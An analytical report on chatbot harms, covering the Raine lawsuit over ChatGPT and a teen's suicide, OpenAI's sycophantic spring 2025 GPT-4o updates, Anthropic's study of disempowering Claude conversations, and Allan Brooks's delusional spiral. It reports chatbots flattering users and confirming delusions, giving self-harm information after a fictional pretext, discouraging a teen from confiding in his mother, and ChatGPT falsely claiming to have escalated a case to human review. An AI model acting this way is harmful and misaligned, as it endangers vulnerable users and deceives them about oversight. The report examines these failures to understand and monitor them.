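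OpenAI seems to have tested the chatbot in a similar way. The complaint cites two results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, from OpenAI's August 2025 safety report on GPT-5. When testers asked one harmful question and recorded one answer, GPT-4o scored 100% in the category for self-harm instructions. In tests with several rounds of conversation, it scored 73.5%. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, so length may not explain the whole gap. Still, a perfect score on isolated questions was weak evidence of how the model would behave with a teenager who wrote to it for hours every night.

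### What account-level aggregation would have required

To add up Adam's flags and track a trend, OpenAI would have had to store each score with its date and account, rather than discard it once the software had decided whether to block the message. It would also have had to carry the total across conversations, since Adam could open a new one at any time. The company already kept such a history for breaches of its rules. Its memory feature also stored personal facts about users for months to tailor replies, and the facts it stored about Adam included his age.

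A running count of someone's suicidal remarks is among the most sensitive kinds of data. Users might object to it even if no employee ever looked at it, and a court or a hacker could obtain it. OpenAI could have reduced the risk by keeping only weekly totals and deleting them after a few months. In Adam's case, weekly totals alone would have shown the change between December and April.

The company would then have needed a rule for picking out accounts. A count of flagged messages alone would catch people who write about suicide for a living or volunteer on a crisis line. Adam's account had other features that such people rarely share: a stated age of 16, a sharp rise in flagged messages, several hours of use a day, and repeated reports of his own attempts, some with photographs. Each is weak or ambiguous alone, except perhaps the reports of attempts. Together they would have put him near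 the top of any sensible list. But this judgement is made with hindsight about one user who died, and it doesn't show how many living users would have ranked as high.

The hardest requirement to meet was having a way to act on flagged messages. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, and it introduced parental controls only after Adam's death. A reviewer who read his messages in March would have had no established way to reach his parents. Adam had a paid ChatGPT Plus subscription, so the company may have held billing details that could lead it to an adult, but using them that way would have required a policy and probably a lawyer's approval.

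Once an account passed the threshold, OpenAI could have made ChatGPT refuse all information about suicide methods, whatever reason the user gave, and stop discouraging him from talking to his family. This would have been less intrusive because nobody would have had to read his chats. A false positive would have done little harm, such as irritating a novelist. These changes would not have brought Adam help from another person, but they might have removed the replies that his parents regard as most dangerous.

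### The comparison with copyright

The Raines argue that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations because it stops others. Their main example is that ChatGPT refuses requests for the full text of *Empire of AI*, a book about the company, because the book is under copyright. They also quote a refusal Adam received when he asked for an image of a famous person. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) summarised the claim, OpenAI used this blocking technology to protect copyright but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

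The Raines' comparison with requests for copyrighted books works well for questions about suicide methods. Such a question is often as easy to recognise from a single message as a request for a book, and refusing it only withholds an answer, so OpenAI needed no trend analysis or human reviewer to do it. But the Raines' excerpts show ChatGPT resisting at first and then giving way after Adam offered a fictional purpose. They don't show what happens when somebody repeatedly asks for a copyrighted book over several months, offering different excuses. The Raines' example is a single prompt and answer, the kind of test they criticise elsewhere in the complaint.

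The comparison works less well for ending a conversation. The quoted refusals turn down one request but leave the chat open, and one offers help with something else. A user who is refused a book can look elsewhere, but a suicidal boy who confides only in the chatbot may have nobody else to talk to if it ends the conversation.

According to the Raines, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse outright to discuss suicide from July 2022 until May 2024. OpenAI then instructed ChatGPT to give people who discussed suicide "a space" to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it also removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care in risky situations. The parents believe that the company made these changes to keep people talking. A wish not to abandon distressed users would explain the May 2024 instructions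 equally well, and both motives may have played a part. The parents also note that Adam's use rose sharply after the February change, but he was already becoming more attached to ChatGPT by then, so the timing doesn't establish what caused the increase.

The lawyers also conflate moderation software with the chatbot's refusals. The software runs separately from the chatbot and scores messages. Most refusals come from the chatbot's training, and the lawyers' own complaint cites OpenAI's account of that training in a copyright case. A trained refusal does not alert anyone. If ChatGPT had refused requests for information about suicide as firmly as it refuses requests for copyrighted books, it would have been less dangerous to Adam, but his parents would still not have known about his four attempts.

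### OpenAI's answer of November 2025

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that the company called the death a tragedy and argued that a full reading of the chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it. According to the filing, ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

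If that count is right, ChatGPT suggested help about three times a week, or roughly once for every four flagged messages. This is a point in OpenAI's favour, because it means the chatbot did not only encourage him. But it also counts against the company's monitoring, because each time, ChatGPT treated something Adam had written as a sign that he needed help. OpenAI's lawyers counted these replies after his death. Software that kept the same count while he was alive would have shown that a 16-year-old had repeatedly needed a crisis line, and that suggesting one was not working.

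The company also said in its filing that Adam had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT (Claims Journal, 2025). Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, added that these thoughts began when he was 11, and that he had told ChatGPT he had increased his dose of a medication which, he said, worsened his depression. The parents' complaint also quotes Adam giving that age, so the two sides agree that he wrote it. His history is relevant to what caused his death and makes any single-cause account hard to believe. It doesn't excuse a failure to notice him, because people with a long history of suicidal thoughts are the ones a monitoring system should find.

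MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quoted the company's statement that in his last weeks Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, and that they had ignored him. This is a distressed boy's account, and no court has heard from the people concerned. In one message he wrote that he had leaned in so that his mother would see a mark, and that she had said nothing. She may not have seen it. The Raines quote ChatGPT telling him a few days later that it was wise, for now, to avoid opening up to her about his pain. Even if ChatGPT recommended trusted people 100 times, it could still have steered him away from one of them when he was ready to speak.

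OpenAI also argued that Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorised use" had contributed to his death. Thubron reported that the company cited terms of service that forbid users to seek advice about suicide or self-harm, and a clause against treating ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. This argument fits a system built to catch rule-breakers, which treats a suicidal user as an offender. If these messages broke the rules, OpenAI had months of violations on one account, yet the Raines allege that it never stopped a conversation. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to work.

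OpenAI's last objection, made to PolitiFact, was that the lawsuit used selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It said it had given the court full transcripts under seal. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published on the day of the filing, that such cases involve private information that requires sensitivity. The complaint about selection has some force, because 100 suggestions to seek help would change the impression that the printed exchanges leave. The flag counts are less open to this criticism because they cover the whole period, although the lawyers chose the thresholds of 50% and 90%. While the logs remain sealed, outsiders cannot check either side's figures, but OpenAI can check both because it has the transcripts and the classifier.

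### The case since February 2026

No court has yet decided whether the Raines' claims are true. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court joined their suit with 11 others against OpenAI (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a judge was assigned to run them together. It also barred new discovery motions in the meantime, though the two sides still had to try to resolve existing disagreements about the evidence they owed each other. If OpenAI kept internal scores for Adam's messages, they will probably come out only through discovery.

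The group of cases has grown since then. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported from a July hearing that there were about two dozen cases, that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and that the litigation could last for years. By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026).

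A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield it from product liability law. The families reply that its design choices are product defects. If ChatGPT is a defective product, the Raines may be able to win without proving that OpenAI was careless. If it is a service, the flag counts matter more, because the Raines will rely more on their negligence claims. Those claims depend on what OpenAI knew or should have known, so the Raines will need to establish whether its software was scoring Adam's messages while he was still alive.

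## User approval and the ChatGPT updates of spring 2025

When Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, ChatGPT's default model was a version of GPT-4o about two weeks old, which OpenAI's staff called GG. Two weeks later, the company replaced GG with HH, a version so flattering that users made fun of it. Within days it brought back GG, which was also sycophantic. OpenAI had chosen HH largely because test users liked it and returned to it more often, but a user in a delusional spiral may also like a model and return to it more often.

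### The March version and the emails to Altman

Nick Turley, who joined OpenAI in 2022 and later ran ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. The decision was controversial at the time because OpenAI's researchers had cared about whether a demonstration impressed people, not whether anyone used it again. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

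GG came out in the last week of March. According to the company's notes, which a user copied to its forum as *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), GPT-4o now felt "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative", followed instructions more accurately and used fewer emojis. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that GG immediately reached second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. The leaderboard also measured approval, so a sycophantic model could do well on it.

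The emails to Altman from users awed by ChatGPT also arrived in March. GG was available only in the last few days of the month, so many of the emails were probably about earlier versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the change to a series of updates in early 2025, after which ChatGPT acted like a friend and told users their ideas were brilliant.

OpenAI's leaders therefore had descriptions of the problem before engineers chose GG's successor. But the emails were anecdotes, and the company chose between versions by comparing test scores and usage figures. OpenAI later described its checks on the April update in detail, and none tested for what these users had reported.

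### How approval ratings enter training

OpenAI explained in a post-mortem on 2 May 2025 how it trains an update. Engineers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal replies. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt and receives a reward for each, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rewarded replies more likely. The reward combines several weighted scores, which measure things such as whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

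Changing the weight given to user approval can reverse which of two replies scores higher. Suppose a user presents a bad business plan, and a frank reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a tenth of the weight and quality has the rest, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.85 to 0.63. If each has half the weight, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. Over many prompts, the second setting would produce a sycophantic model, even if nobody intended to make one.

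OpenAI believed that something similar had happened with HH. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company wrote that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that researchers also trained GPT-4o updates on users' choices between millions of pairs of slightly different answers.

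Users' approval counts again in the A/B test, in which the company tries a new version on a small share of users before releasing it. Because the company assigns the versions at random, it can attribute a clear difference in ratings or return visits to the update.

This is a reliable way to learn which version users prefer on average, but it doesn't show why they prefer it, and an average can hide harm to a few. If an update pleased 999 users in a thousand and fed the delusions of the remaining user, the average would still rise. The harmed user might even raise it by coming back every day. A short test could also end before a delusional spiral had done any visible damage.

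### The release and withdrawal of HH

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI also ran what it calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team created a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss the sycophancy.

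OpenAI gave a milder account, writing that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal review. Otherwise the employees' version seems more credible, since three people gave it and OpenAI had a reason to play down a warning it had ignored. In both accounts, staff with relevant experience had doubts, and the company released HH anyway because test users had responded well, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

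OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day, when Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality", as Neowin (2025) reported. Users immediately began posting complaints that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

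That version was GG. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding. On 2 May the company wrote that users now had a version "with more balanced responses". GG was more balanced than HH, but Altman had posted after the release of HH that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of those updates.

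Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that ChatGPT was a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people throughout that spring and summer. One of them was Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had invented a formula that could break the internet. Withdrawing HH did not end the problem, although restoring GG did not necessarily cause these crises.

### What OpenAI tested and what it overlooked

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, a short statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025) called the statement "relatively thin", but thought it notable that OpenAI had published an explanation at all.

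The post-mortem of 2 May is more useful because it lists the checks OpenAI ran before releasing an update. OpenAI tested the model on question sets covering maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and HH's results generally looked good. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. The A/B test measured ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. Only the hands-on testers had noticed a problem, and they had no score to weigh against the favourable results.

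OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a chatbot reflects the user's attitudes, but this work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor that makes Claude, had developed a suitable test in 2022.

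Such a test would probably have caught HH, whose flattery was obvious in single replies, but it might have missed a model that agreed a little too readily in each of several hundred replies. Testing for delusional spirals requires long conversations with a simulated user whose beliefs become stranger as the model affirms them.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B results looked good. These were sensible changes to how it chose new versions, but they did nothing to find people whom earlier versions might already have harmed. OpenAI acknowledged that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, and wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. It did not mention the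 March emails in either statement.

### Why users complained about flattery and not delusion

Someone who asks about a soggy cereal cafe as a joke already knows the idea is bad, so the chatbot's praise looks ridiculous and he posts a screenshot. The same praise may seem like confirmation to someone who sincerely thinks he has overturned physics, and lead him to ask another question.

Users who joke about ChatGPT's flattery may also press thumbs-down and use it less, while users who believe the flattery have no reason to complain. OpenAI therefore heard within hours about flattery that mostly embarrassed the company, but seldom heard from the users in most danger.

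The March emails were a rare and valuable case of believers describing their beliefs to the company. A thumbs-up from the same people would only have added one to a total, but an employee reading their emails could see that something was wrong even though the writers were delighted.

The difference in who complains may also explain why GG lasted longer than HH. HH's flattery was so crude that sceptical users noticed it at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. GG's flattery was milder and provoked no comparable outcry. If a company reduces sycophancy only until the complaints stop, it will end up with a model whose flattery is too subtle to bother sceptics but may still persuade people who want to believe it. One episode cannot prove that this usually happens, but it is a reason not to treat the end of complaints as evidence of safety.

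### How users rated harmful conversations with Claude

The best evidence on whether people approve of harmful conversations comes from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as a user coming to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really his own, or act against his values. A transcript seldom shows what happened to the user afterwards, so they mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause disempowerment.

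A small AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test when there are only four levels.

To measure user approval, the researchers applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down from late 2024 to late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations. The table combines the two samples and takes its frequencies from Anthropic's summary of the study.

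| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential, December 2025 | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where distortion appeared to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

The last column matters most for delusions. Users who sent a relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it tended to rate the conversation badly. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still rated theirs well, and most said they still held the belief rather than expressing regret. Approval ratings can therefore reveal harm that users recognise, but deluded users do not recognise the harm to them.

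The conversations about false beliefs resemble delusional spirals. In the severe group, Claude told users that they were prophets or that their families and the intelligence services were conspiring against them, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". The most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement with what the user already suspected, and Claude rarely invented the falsehood. In most of the patterns the researchers identified, the distortion grew over the conversation.

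Severe cases were rare. Those involving beliefs about reality made up 0.076% of conversations. The researchers calculated that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. This figure counts conversations rather than people, and one user in a spiral could account for many of them.

The findings on ratings have several weaknesses. Users chose which conversations to rate, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. The study could not show how the same users would have rated a more honest reply. Its categories also include much milder cases than delusion. In one example classed as disempowering, a tired and hungry user asked Claude to decide for him, and it told him to eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The above-average ratings in the third column may partly reflect gratitude for such advice. That explanation is less convincing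 for conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs, which also received above-average ratings. The study covers Claude, so the rates may not hold for ChatGPT, but Anthropic had little to gain from publishing such a result about its own product.

Training on human preferences does not have to reproduce this bias. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people will favour and that companies use to supply rewards in training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and the preference model picked the best from increasingly large sets of these replies. The share of disempowering replies among its picks did not change substantially as the sets grew. Other training goals had apparently offset the effect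 of user approval without reversing it. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that its main reward had limited sycophancy until the April update weakened that reward's influence.

Ratings could still be useful for monitoring if companies examined the conversations users approved of instead of only counting the approvals. For example, a thumbs-up on a reply confirming that the neighbours are spies is a sign that the chatbot may be reinforcing a delusion. When a Claude user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic receives the full conversation without the user's name. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the model, its users or their choice of what to rate. Because the conversations are anonymous, a company can use them to find problems with its product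 but not to help a particular user. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards worked mainly on individual exchanges and might miss patterns that develop over time.

### The case for counting return visits

OpenAI defended its interest in return visits in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), where it counted them as a sign of usefulness. The company said it did not judge success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product had worked.

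This is a reasonable argument for most users. A student who gets good help with Spanish verbs is more likely to come back than one who gets wrong answers. Return visits are also a better measure of usefulness than hours of use, which go up when a chatbot is slow or long-winded. Even HH's advantage in the A/B test may have come partly from real improvements, since the update was also meant to improve memory and provide more recent information.

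Some users also credit GPT-4o's warmth with helping them. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, describes Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona who says the model talked him out of a suicide attempt. This is one person's account, as are many of the accounts of harm, but it is a reason not to treat every attachment to a chatbot as a symptom.

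The student and the believer both come back every day, so counting return visits cannot distinguish them. Session length, time of day and message content might, and OpenAI had all three. In the same August statement, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and said it had changed how it used feedback. It also introduced a pop-up that suggested a break during long sessions, which users could dismiss by clicking "Keep chatting".

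That month OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Users protested, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It later said some of them preferred the older model's "conversational style and warmth" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*). In October Turley told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

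OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. The company cited the model's declining use, but people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had also found its potential for harm difficult to contain. On 12 June, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records could show whether anyone at the company had checked if the most frequent users were also the ones in trouble.

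## Allan Brooks and the classifiers run after the fact

Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, began a conversation with ChatGPT on 6 May 2025, about a week after OpenAI brought back GG. The conversation took over his life, and for three weeks he believed he had found a new kind of mathematics that endangered the internet. After he recovered, he let Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, read the full transcript. Adler then ran some of OpenAI's research software on ChatGPT's replies.

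### Three weeks in May

Brooks was 47, a single father of three in Cobourg, Ontario, with no history of mental illness. According to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on his behalf, he had used ChatGPT since 2023 to draft emails and help with work. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) says 6 May began unremarkably, with Brooks lying on the couch beside his eight-year-old son.

Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT began as thought experiments, then led to a formula with supposedly limitless uses, and then to a warning that the technology the world runs on was in imminent danger. Wilkins reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Brooks skipped meals and sleep to keep talking and emailed safety officials across North America. According to The Logic, he also alleges that ChatGPT convinced him that at least one national security agency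 was watching him. His lawyers say he spent more than 300 hours in the conversations over 21 days, or over 14 hours a day.

He had doubts throughout. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who summarised the case for a psychiatry podcast, write that ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times that the discovery was real. At one point he asked whether it was just hyping him up. These were sensible questions, but he was asking the chatbot that had encouraged the belief. He stopped believing in the discovery after he took the theory to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which presumably assessed it without a three-week history of agreeing with him. One case doesn't show that consulting a second chatbot usually helps.

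Brooks sued OpenAI in Los Angeles in November 2025, in one of seven cases filed together. He alleges that the company rushed GPT-4o to market without proper safety testing and that ChatGPT urged him to publicise his discovery, which ruined his reputation. Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design* reports that OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. The company added that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

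### Why the conversation fitted no category

The moderation classifier had no category for Brooks's messages, which were about mathematics and computer security, or for ChatGPT's praise, which caused the harm. An abuse investigator looking for hackers might have noticed talk of breaking the internet's defences, but would have found a man trying to alert the authorities. Such praise does not harm most people, but ChatGPT repeated it for weeks to someone who was acting on it.

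The usage record was more revealing. After two years of ordinary use, Brooks's account was suddenly active for most of every day. He also asked the chatbot fifty times whether it was telling him the truth, which a programmer working similar hours to meet a deadline would be unlikely to do. Software could have searched for such questions fairly easily, since people tend to phrase them in similar ways. They are a useful signal because they express the user's own doubt before he has recovered enough to complain.

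### What Adler found

Adler published his analysis in early October 2025. He used classifiers that OpenAI had built for a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and released publicly. More than 85% of the ChatGPT messages he scored showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness", according to Landymore in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

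*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) explains how the classifiers work. Each one is a question, such as whether the chatbot's message uses a pet name. A language model answers it "yes", "no" or "unsure" for one marked message, and can read earlier messages for context that the moderation tool lacked when it scored Adam Raine's last photograph. The model's instructions are also to disregard any story the user wants help writing, which would reduce the confusion between fiction and real distress that role play caused on Character.AI.

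OpenAI had these classifiers before Brooks's spiral began. The catalogue entry for the code, ecosyste.ms' *emoclassifiers* (2025), dates the public repository to 17 March 2025, seven weeks earlier. Adler wrote that if someone at OpenAI had been using them, "the concerning signs were there."

Adler went further when Nolan (2025) interviewed him for *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, arguing that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". His wording suggests that OpenAI had the scores and ignored them, but his results show only that the software could produce such scores. The 377 flags in Adam Raine's case can't establish more than that either. Landymore noted that OpenAI had not said it was using these classifiers on live conversations.

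### The study behind the classifiers

In the first part of the study, OpenAI examined how people used ChatGPT in practice, concentrating on its voice mode. In November 2024, 4,076 users, including 1,743 very heavy users of voice mode, answered a pop-up survey. Software also labelled more than 3 million conversations for emotional content without any employee reading them.

OpenAI followed about 6,000 of the heavy users for three months by linking the labels to internal account identifiers. It calculated the daily share of each person's conversations that had a given label, then fitted a line to see whether that share was rising or falling. The share was level or falling for most people but rose for a small group.

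OpenAI was already aggregating emotional signals by account months before Brooks's spiral. The study stored the labels but not the text, so the company also had a way to limit the intrusion. But the study was meant to describe a population, and its published method has no step for checking on a user whose emotional signals are increasing.

The second part was a 28-day trial, which *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

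Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the study, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. They also scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use (signs of addiction such as preoccupation and loss of control). The average differences were small. An increase of one standard deviation in daily use was associated with about 0.03 points more loneliness on a four-point scale and 0.1 points more dependence on a five-point scale.

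The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topic but not the time spent, so the link with heavy use is only a correlation. People who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, changes in the whole group may have come from the season or the holidays.

Brooks's use was far outside the trial's range. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65. Brooks's daily average was about 30 times that maximum, although the trial's method of estimating time tends to undercount. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the effects of 14 hours of use a day, but better evidence about which users to study. Phang and colleagues warned that harm would probably affect a small group of users and could be hidden in an average, and they urged companies to study the most engaged people.

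### How ordinary conversations would score

Adler's percentages are hard to interpret without comparable figures for typical users' conversations. If ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with almost everyone in May 2025, a score of 85% would be evidence of a fault in the product but would not distinguish Brooks's conversations from other users'.

The two labels Adler cites are not among the 25 classifiers that OpenAI used for most of the study, so they presumably come from a later set of 53. Phang and colleagues ran the later set only on the trial's conversations and charted the results by task, type of chatbot and time spent. The trial's participants are a poor comparison group for Brooks because they were paid volunteers who mostly had short chats, often on assigned topics, and used a version of GPT-4o from before the spring updates.

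Fang and colleagues give exact rates for another group of classifiers, which they wrote to detect supportive and improper behaviour by the chatbot. The table lists some of these rates beside Adler's figures.

| What the classifier looks for | Whose conversations | Share of ChatGPT's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming the user's uniqueness | Brooks | over 90% |
| Unwavering agreement | Brooks | over 85% |
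| Empathy | Trial participants using text | 47% |
| Validating the user's feelings | Trial participants using text | 15% |
| Encouraging excessive use | Trial participants using text | 1% |

The second and third rows answer different questions, so the gap between them does not measure how abnormal Brooks's conversation was. But the lower rows show how much the normal rate depends on the question. Empathy was common, and it varied so much between participants (standard deviation 31 percentage points) that a rate near 80% was probably not unusual. A monitoring system that treated empathy as a warning sign would flag a large share of users. Encouragement of excessive use was rare enough that an account with a high rate would stand out.

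The data from real use are more encouraging. For most of the main classifiers, most heavy users triggered a label in less than 1% of their conversations, while a few triggered it in more than half. Brooks would have stood out if agreement followed the same pattern, but it may not have. Many of those labels concern a user's attachment to the chatbot, which varies from person to person, whereas the model tended to agree with its users, probably more so that spring than when OpenAI collected these data.

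Agreement is also appropriate when the user is right. A chatbot should say "yes" twenty times to a student who solves twenty equations correctly, and a classifier that detects only agreement would give the same result for her as for Brooks. To distinguish the two cases, it would also need to measure how plausible the claims were, or at least how grand they had become.

Long conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. In the main study, OpenAI counted a whole conversation as positive if a single message triggered the classifier. A classifier that is wrong about 1% of messages would mislabel about 10% of harmless conversations with 10 messages, and 95% of those with 300. Phang and colleagues describe a correction that scores a conversation by how often a random sample of its messages would include a positive one. With samples of 10, a 300-message conversation with three false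 alarms scores about 0.1 instead of 1, while one in which 85% of messages are positive still scores almost exactly 1. Adler counted individual messages, so his figures do not have this bias.

The main set of classifiers might have missed Brooks. To save computing, OpenAI first checked each conversation for five broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. It applied the more specific classifiers only if it found a relevant theme. A long discussion of a formula might not contain any of them, at least at first. The later set, which worked on Brooks's transcript, had no such filter. Running it therefore took more computing, which made it harder to apply to hundreds of millions of people and is one reason the researchers used it only on the trial.

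The best available comparison is with Brooks's own earlier conversations. His account held about two years of ordinary use, and if ChatGPT's rate of agreement had jumped in May 2025, the jump would be more informative than the rate itself. OpenAI could also score other users' long technical conversations from the same weeks. One transcript isn't enough to tell whether other spirals look alike. Moore and colleagues examined that question using the logs of 19 users.

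If one ordinary account in a thousand matched Brooks's scores, the classifiers would produce about 700,000 false positives among the 700 million people then using ChatGPT each week. Also screening for hours of use and repeated requests for reassurance like his would reduce that number, though only OpenAI has the data to work out by how much. Phang and colleagues regarded the classifiers as a way to describe patterns of use, not as a precise guide to individual conversations. Adler's analysis is strong evidence that OpenAI could have noticed its chatbot over-validating people, but weaker evidence that it could have picked out Brooks.

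### The report that ChatGPT never sent

Brooks eventually told OpenAI what had happened, so the company did not need a classifier to find him at that point. When he realised that the discovery was worthless, he demanded that ChatGPT report itself. It replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", then claimed that it had submitted several critical flags and that staff would read the session. When he pressed for proof, it said that phrases such as "I'm in distress" automatically triggered an alert.

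ChatGPT could not trigger a human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew this, but he found ChatGPT's claims so convincing that he asked the company whether something had changed. OpenAI confirmed that nothing had.

A false confirmation like this can be worse than having no way to report at all, because a user who thinks staff are reading his case may stop trying to reach them. It also wasted a clear signal, since a user who tells the chatbot to report itself is making a user report, even if in the wrong place. OpenAI could have searched for such requests, or for replies in which ChatGPT promised a human review, and sent those conversations to human reviewers.

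Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself, more than once, and included excerpts from the conversation. He told them that ChatGPT had "a severe psychological impact" on him. According to Landymore, the replies became more generic over time, and one explained how to change the name that ChatGPT used for him. Adler found that support staff had not passed the case to the Trust & Safety team.

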